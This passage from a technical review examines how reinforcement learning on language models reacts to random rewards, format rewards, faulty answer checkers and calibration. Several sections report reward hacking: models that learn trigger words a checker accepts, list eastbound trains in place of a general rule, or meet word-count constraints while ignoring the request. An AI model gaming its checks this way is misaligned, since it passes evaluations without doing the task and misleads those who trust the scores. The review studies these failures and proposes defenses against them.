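The size of a format reward can also matter. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about long videos by choosing which frames to examine. A large format reward taught the model to guess early. To see how this can happen, suppose an immediate guess is right 40% of the time and always has the correct format. Examining more frames raises the chance of being right to 60%, but the extra steps lower the chance of perfect formatting to 75%. If correctness and format are each worth 1, the average reward is 1.40 for guessing and 1.35 for examining more frames. If format is worth only 0.2, the averages are 0.60 for guessing and 0.75 for examining more frames.

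### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a random reward, given to each response with a probability of one half. Unlike a format reward, it contains no information about the response. They also trained the model with four other rewards, including one given for matching the model's most common answer before training and another given only for matching a wrong answer that the model had often produced. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points, from a starting value of 49.4%.

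| Reward for | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Any answer in a box | +22.0 | +13.8 |
| Nothing (random) | +15.6 | +21.4 |

The result depended heavily on the starting model. The Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested gained little from random rewards or got worse. The prompt also complicates the comparison. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as the random reward added.

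Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

They then tested whether code reasoning itself improves accuracy. Forcing each response to begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose Python responses were already more often correct than its others. The same words lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose Python responses were not more often correct. When they rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

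This does not explain why random rewards would favor code. Because the rewards are random, most of the penalized responses are right whenever most of the rewarded ones are, and the average advantage of any kind of response is zero. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the training algorithm, memorized test questions and abilities the model already had.

### The clipping explanation

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can raise accuracy because of clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change a token's probability. With a typical cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase. A token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the cap, though clipping still limits its decreases. Random rewards could therefore push the model toward what it already tends to write. In their experiments, random rewards raised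 accuracy when clipping was active. When they avoided clipping in any of three ways, accuracy rose or fell by chance in individual runs, with no reliable gain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the reverse on the same model, which often improved with clipping off and could get worse with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

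That ratio doesn't rule out a drift. The unclipped part is noise with an average of zero, so its sum over n responses grows only with the square root of n. A correction that always pointed in the same direction would add up in proportion to n and match the noise after about 300 responses, fewer than a single training step used. The training runs without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation, because the models still improved.

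Clipping consistently made the model's next-token predictions more concentrated on a few tokens as training went on, while training without clipping made them more spread out. Training on pure noise can therefore raise confidence as measured by token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's strength. If n of the G responses to a question are right, they show that random rewards deprive the right responses of an expected

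n(G − n) / G

in total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, compared with a correct reward. For groups of 16, this loss is 4 when eight responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. A strong model therefore has less to lose. In line with this, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although it later collapsed in that run, which had no clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match these gains.

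The formula can explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve. It gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two of 16 responses are correct. The loss equals the advantage a correct reward would have given, so with random rewards the correct responses have an expected advantage of zero in either case.

### Memorized test questions

Fine-tuning may raise a model's test score just by triggering recall of answers it saw during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this explains the Qwen results. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general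 reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

Results on newer questions support this explanation. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

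Format rewards hold up better on unfamiliar questions. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 and two other test sets they considered free of contamination. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the correctness reward. A model that has learned to finish its answers can do so on any problem, including ones it has not seen before.

### Ability the model already had

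Random rewards can also help on problems the model cannot have memorized. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, using copies saved at different points in its original training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also produced large gains in copies saved after the developers had begun a final stage of training on selected, task-focused text.

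Mao and colleagues then took one copy from just before the final stage and another from shortly after it began, and compared them on identical data. Each copy wrote a set of responses, the researchers assigned the responses random rewards, and both copies trained on both sets. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

| Responses written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Highest accuracy after |
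|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from each set, although the responses and rewards were the same. The number of right answers that happened to receive a reward cannot explain that difference, so something about the model itself must affect the gain.

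Random rewards help less than the highest scores suggest. One of the runs in the second row gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run by its test accuracy also uses information about the right answers, which the random reward did not. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence, because a single lucky run cannot explain it.

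In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training can evidently strengthen behavior that an instruction evokes, even without a problem to solve. Some of the gain may come from following the requested format. The share of readable answers would help show whether it does.

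Memorization probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain these results on new problems. They fit better with the view that random updates sometimes strengthen a useful behavior the model already has. They do not show why the updates favor such behaviors or whether clipping contributes.

### Using bad rewards to study ordinary training

Random and format-only rewards are useful controls. If a new training method improves a model no more than a random reward does, the improvement is not evidence that the model learned anything about correctness from the method's reward. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, including training on a single example, on several model families. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but often did not improve other models.

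Random and correct rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's behavior in different ways. With random rewards, which produced a gain of 21.4 points, the model came to use code in nearly every response. With correct rewards, which produced a gain of 29.1 points, its use of code first rose and then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The 7.7-point difference between the gains is therefore not a measure of how much mathematics the correct rewards taught the model.

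The legal experiment likewise shows how extreme a model's behavior can become when nothing in the reward discourages exploiting surface features, but not how often ordinary training causes such a collapse. Experiments that keep the correctness reward and vary only the format or length term are closer to what developers do. In the few described here, results ranged from gains in both accuracy and format to most responses being cut off before the end.

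## Experiments in which the answer checker makes errors tied to format

A developer can reward format without meaning to. If the answer checker accepts wrong answers in some formats or rejects right answers in others, a reward meant for correctness also depends on how the model formats its answers.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects.

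### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. If a share p of the responses to a question are right, the mean reward is

m = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + Jp, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Subtracting this mean gives a right answer an expected advantage of J(1 − p) and a wrong one −Jp. With a perfect checker, the values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, J is 0.7, so 70% of the learning signal remains.

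GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ changes this factor somewhat. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the gap is 70% of what it would be without checker errors when half the responses are right. It falls to 56% when a tenth are right, because the false positives increase the spread of the rewards.

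The sign of J sets the direction of learning. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards, accuracy rose if J was positive and fell if it was negative. Their theory predicts that a positive J changes only the speed of learning, but real training runs end before slower runs catch up. Even when the errors are random, J alone doesn't determine the accuracy reached. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

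### When a single word earns the reward

A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they depend on a feature of its responses, but not if they are random. For example, a checker might accept every right answer and also any response containing a certain word. If 2% of wrong responses contain the word, J is 0.98 and the checker looks nearly perfect. But on hard questions, responses with the word earn more reward than most others, so training makes the word more common. Once every response contains it, J is 0 and every reward is 1, so the model can learn nothing more from the rewards.

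Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose true answers they could always compute. They trained two models for 500 steps each, changing only the checker's errors. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
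| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When "Certainly" was the trigger, the models started with that word and then gave a mostly correct calculation. Accuracy rose and then plateaued. Part of the rise may come from more consistent sampling rather than better arithmetic, since the untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right when the researchers sampled from it less randomly.

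With "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result. The reward thus reinforced a whole way of answering that gave wrong answers. In the experiments with random rewards, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Python responses were right more often than its other responses, so a shift toward code helped.

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

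Reliability matters because it changes how much reward the trigger earns. If responses with the trigger are almost never right, a trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5 on average, which beats honest answers only while the model gets fewer than half the sums right. A trigger that always works earns 1, which honest answers can never beat. At 50% reliability, the models presumably learned the arithmetic before the trigger became common. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low "conditional advantage", but that quantity depends on true correctness, not on how often the trigger works.

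### Which triggers cause a collapse

The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage that responses containing it would receive with a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others in their groups, and negative if they are right less often. Egashira and colleagues propose that the outcome depends mainly on this value and on how often the trigger appears before training.

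To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B another 51 times, using a different three-token phrase as the trigger each time. These four runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

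The model rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common than "reason step by", and the model stopped using it as it learned to add correctly. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers became more common as right answers did, and accuracy then stalled.

The rule describes these runs well, but it can't yet be used to make precise forecasts. Each phrase had only one run, 18 runs ended early, and every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses to the same kind of problem. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires a perfect checker, which developers usually lack.

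The checker's overall error rate is an even worse predictor of how accurate the trained model will be. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted nearly correct answers whether they were too high or too low with one that accepted them only if they erred in one direction. The second checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

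### How false negatives favor one format

False negatives can change a model's format even when they barely reduce its accuracy. Suppose four responses are correct, but the checker accepts only the one with a boxed answer. GRPO then favors that response over the others, just as it would under a format reward.

Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers containing the symbol `\[`, which opens a displayed formula. The models learned to avoid the symbol and reached 85.2% and 93.0% accuracy, almost as high as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the detector to misclassify it. Both models still learned the arithmetic, though more slowly.

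Checkers used in practice reject many correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A common rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 responses that contained an answer box. Two other language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct, and the researchers found one wrong answer in a sample of 200 of those. The checker's mistakes came mainly from differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

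The 38.5% differs from the FNR because it is a share of rejected answers rather than of right answers. The 87,000 responses are less than 9% of the model's responses, but they still matter for training because they can make a question look impossible. Early in a training run on difficult problems, for about 50% of the questions, the checker found no right answer among the eight responses, while the language models found none for 35%. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting these errors raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

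Trivial formatting details cause many checker errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of them. With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, adding a period after an expression could make the checker reject an answer it had accepted.

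These percentages show how many irrelevant habits a model could learn from its checker. They don't estimate how often the checkers reject real responses, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. They also cover somewhat different sets of rewrites, because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds it was supposed to handle.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. One set, GSM8K, required the marker "####" before the final answer, and the other required a box. In three runs with different learned reward models, Qwen3-8B came to use the box for both sets. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.0% to zero, while its score on the other set rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%. The zero reflects a format mismatch, not a complete loss of mathematical ability. The learned reward models did not enforce the difference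 between the two instructions.

### Checks that cover only part of the task

A checker can produce false positives without a programming mistake if it correctly tests one property of an answer when the developer wants several. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built an example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After the model was trained with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

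Moya and colleagues also give the exact condition for such a split. Let a be the share of responses that the checker accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, true accuracy is a(1 − h). Over a short period, accuracy falls when

a × (increase in h) > (1 − h) × (increase in a).

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers replace right ones among the accepted responses. The right side is the accuracy gained because the checker accepts more responses. Reward depends only on a, so it can keep rising throughout.

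They prove that even a complete record of the training rewards can't reveal the problem, because the same responses and rewards would appear whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting it requires outside information about correctness. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point does not remove this limit. In the digit experiment, checking a random quarter of the accepted responses and using the results to correct the updates raised accuracy to 95.2%. The researchers designed the task and the model's initial training to make the shortcut easy to find, so the experiment does not measure how often such failures arise.

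*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a less artificial case using logic puzzles. Models read descriptions of trains and had to give a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer assigned the right direction to each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because renaming makes a list of names fail but does not affect a general rule.

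On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed only before the renaming. GPT-5 gave one, and GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting and 59 at its highest. Helff and colleagues link the shortcut to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because they found no shortcuts in models that they believed had not received this training. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models that did receive this training also showed no shortcuts.

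Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the rewarded score and the score after renaming separated after about 250 steps. By step 500, the rewarded score was about 3.5 points higher on a scale of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, almost no gap appeared.

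Instruction-following tests have a similar weakness. They often attach a requirement that a program can check, such as a word count, to an open-ended request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that models could meet the requirement while ignoring the request. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed.

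Training on these checks made the problem worse. Across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of requirements met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. Another language model rated the quality, so the exact scores depend on that model, but its ratings were not part of the training reward.

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate how well a response fits the request without the added requirement. It calculates the average log-probability of the response's tokens and compares it with two reference responses that the original model wrote before training, one with the requirement and one without it. The reward then depends on where the new response falls:

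- below the value for the response with the requirement, it earns only the checker's reward;
- between the two values, it earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one requirement;
- above the value for the response without the requirement, it earns nothing.

The upper limit is necessary because rewarding high probability without one led the model to repeat predictable phrases. With CALIF, quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The share of requirements met rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as without CALIF. Some of the lost gain was presumably never useful, since it came from responses that did not answer the request.

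Learned verifiers can also reward wording. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. After training, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, that part of the gain depended on style. Language models used as judges can be induced to approve empty responses.

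### How hard verifiable rewards are to game

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Many researchers have nevertheless assumed that verifiable rewards are difficult to game. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that describes these rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. For proof checkers, that argument is sound only with respect to the formal statement.

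For short mathematical answers, the evidence mostly supports the assumption. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. There are exceptions, such as a checker in Xin's audit that allowed a relative error of 0.01% and so accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. But a model would have to get very close to the right answer to benefit from this error.

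Models do not always exploit an imperfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang in which incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of 177 responses to mathematical problems, including 101 responses that the checkers had accepted. The audit traced no errors to a faulty checker and found no reward hacking. However, a sample of that size could easily miss a false positive rate of a few percent among accepted answers.

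The claim is much weaker when the checker tests only part of what the developer wants, as in the logic puzzles and the instruction-following tests. A model can then earn the full reward with an easier kind of answer than the intended one, without having to find a bug, and training can make these easier answers more common.

Developers can look for such answers before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many generated inputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. This can reveal a flaw, but not whether a particular model will exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding the word "python" ruined two models but had no effect on a third, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training.

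## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes models overconfident

To show that training made a model overconfident, an experiment has to compare the same model before and after, because most models are overconfident to begin with. Many researchers expect training to increase overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models had well-calibrated next-token probabilities after their original training and lost much of that calibration in fine-tuning. Those studies mostly concerned supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. Experiments with correctness rewards have had more mixed results.

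### Stated confidence before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained three models with a reward based only on correctness and measured the models' stated confidence before and after training. The "other tasks" are question sets that the training did not cover.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
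| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 |

In the first row, ECE falls on HotpotQA because the model became more accurate, while calibration seems to worsen elsewhere. The trained model's HotpotQA scores (an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50) are what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. At 63.0% accuracy, a constant 26% would give the same scores, but a histogram shows that almost all of the model's stated confidences lie between 90% and 100%.

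Average confidence before training was at most about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other tasks, so it rose by roughly seven points or more on both. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than offset the increase in confidence. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by six points.

The damage to calibration on other tasks is more worrying, but it is not robust. It does not appear with OLMo-2-7B or Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA also barely changed, so training may have altered that model very little. The prompts also differed, because only the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had to analyze its confidence before answering. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to analyze its uncertainty too, its ECE on the other tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, just below the untrained model's 0.40. This comparison is arguably fairer,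 and it shows almost no sign that training harmed calibration on those tasks.

On another task, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated by coincidence. Its usual confidence of 85% to 100% was close to the models' accuracy on the test, which was about 90%.

### Token probabilities during training

Ma and colleagues measured token-based confidence throughout a training run, not just at the start and end. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems, and sampled eight responses to each problem in AIME 2024. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but they report the same two error values as averages over five test sets, so it is unclear which questions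 the values describe.

The direction of the change is clear, but its size is hard to interpret. The published formula defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of 0.99987, and the model would write the identical solution nearly every time. The reported confidence is more likely an average over tokens, in which case 0.88 is an ordinary value. But most tokens in a solution are routine words and symbols, so their average probability doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right. If so, the curves show that the model's writing became more predictable, and the calibration error compares that predictability with accuracy. As described in the section on measurement, the same model's overconfidence fell when Ma and colleagues used its stated confidence instead.

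### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on the same decisions

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared two kinds of fine-tuning on tasks that end in a choice from a fixed list. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and deciding whether a user's prompt was safe. For each task, they trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples, then tested them on new examples from the same dataset and on a dataset not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the token naming its choice.

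With supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to output the correct choice immediately, whereas with GRPO they reasoned first and received the usual binary reward. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent. The "GRPO + token loss" rows show results for a remedy that Yaldiz and colleagues developed.

| Test set | Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | None | 67.5 / 29.9 | 77.0 / 21.0 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
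| | Supervised | 68.6 / 7.4 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 |
| | GRPO | 73.7 / 24.4 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| | GRPO + token loss | 73.7 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 | 82.4 / 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | None | 78.8 / 19.0 | 88.4 / 10.7 | 91.6 / 7.2 |
| | Supervised | 79.2 / 4.6 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 91.8 / 4.3 |
| | GRPO | 86.2 / 11.5 | 92.8 / 6.7 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| | GRPO + token loss | 88.3 / 5.3 | 93.7 / 1.9 | 95.6 / 1.8 |
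| OpenAI Moderation | None | 82.2 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 24.3 | 81.8 / 17.3 |
| | Supervised | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 |
| | GRPO | 87.8 / 12.2 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| | GRPO + token loss | 88.6 / 8.7 | 89.6 / 7.1 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | None | 74.9 / 23.0 | 80.9 / 18.2 | 83.6 / 15.5 |
| | Supervised | 76.0 / 11.9 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| | GRPO | 79.8 / 20.2 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 86.2 / 13.5 |
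| | GRPO + token loss | 80.0 / 15.5 | 87.6 / 8.9 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

On average, GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than supervised training but had about twice the expected calibration error (ECE), 13.3% against 6.3%. But in all 12 comparisons, ECE was lower after GRPO than before training. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an upper limit on average confidence, which was between 97% and 99% before GRPO and between 98% and 100% after it. Confidence began close to the maximum and stayed there while accuracy rose. Yaldiz and colleagues likewise attribute most of the fall in ECE to the rise in accuracy.

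The advantage of supervised training is harder to explain because the supervised models both learned from a different signal and answered without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning could by itself lower the probability of the answer token. Measuring the untrained models' confidence when they answer immediately would help separate the two effects.

### Why the answer token is almost always certain

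To find the source of the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models before training. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task. They conclude that reinforcement learning cannot improve calibration because it has no calibrated responses to reinforce.

This shortage matters mainly when the reward depends on calibration, and a correctness reward does not. Wang and colleagues similarly find that when a model starts out stating only a few habitual confidence values, training with a confidence reward explores too few alternatives.

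In a second experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues took prompts that a model had classified as safe and replaced its reasoning with text it had written about a different prompt, ending in "unsafe". The model then switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This supports Damani and colleagues' explanation of inflated token probabilities. The answer token evidently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

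Their remedy therefore uses GRPO to train every token except the answer token, which a separate loss pulls toward a target distribution. The target puts all the probability on the chosen option if the answer is right and spreads it equally over all the options if the answer is wrong. Average ECE fell to 8.5% with no loss of average accuracy, although accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped by 2.7 points for the 4B model and 1.4 for the 8B one.

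This target still leaves some overconfidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and there are K options, the loss is smallest when the chosen option has the probability

p + (1 − p)/K.

For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" with p = 0.8, the chosen option gets a probability of 0.9, which is ten points too high. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the equal spread so that the chosen option would never be less probable than the others, because then the final answer would contradict the reasoning.

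### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a correctness reward, with three other versions. One had no further training. Another had supervised training on correct solutions from a stronger model. The third was trained by distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities. All three trained versions used the same mathematics problems.

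The second column below measures how well the model's confidence before reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The last two columns give the accuracy of a majority vote, first among all responses and then among the most confident 10%. All figures are averages over four test sets.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
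| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The confidence of the model trained with reinforcement learning was the least informative before reasoning but the most useful for combining finished answers. Selecting confident responses substantially helped only this model and hurt the supervised and distilled ones. Li and colleagues found that its right and wrong responses began with nearly the same confidence, which diverged once the response had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, wrong responses became more confident than right ones toward the end. When Li and colleagues measured confidence over only the last 40% of each response from the reinforcement-trained model and kept the most confident 5% of responses, voting reached 63.5% accuracy.

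The confidence scores behind the AUROC of 0.320 are also informative. If a developer reversed the ranking and treated low confidence as a sign of an easy problem, the AUROC would be 0.680, the highest of the four. The original AUROC was below 0.5 on all four test sets, so the reversal is at least consistent for this model.

Most of the gain from selecting confident responses came from the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025 and did not change on AMC 2023. Because the confidence measure is not a probability, the experiment can't show whether any of the models was overconfident, and it does not conflict with the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues observed.

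### Refusing questions that have no answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on the DeepScaleR problems. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. Since all the training problems had answers, refusing never earned a reward.

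They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% after. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets, and nine of the 12 final rates were 2% or lower. The drop is consistent with training on a binary reward, which encourages guessing. However, most of the models rarely refused even before training.

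Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding models for refusing them largely reversed the effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the same mathematics problems, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4%. Accuracy usually fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by 10 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But none of their answerable test sets contained factual questions of that kind, so a model that had learned to write "I don't know" in response to every non-mathematical question would have scored just as well.

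### Rewards that favor confident wording

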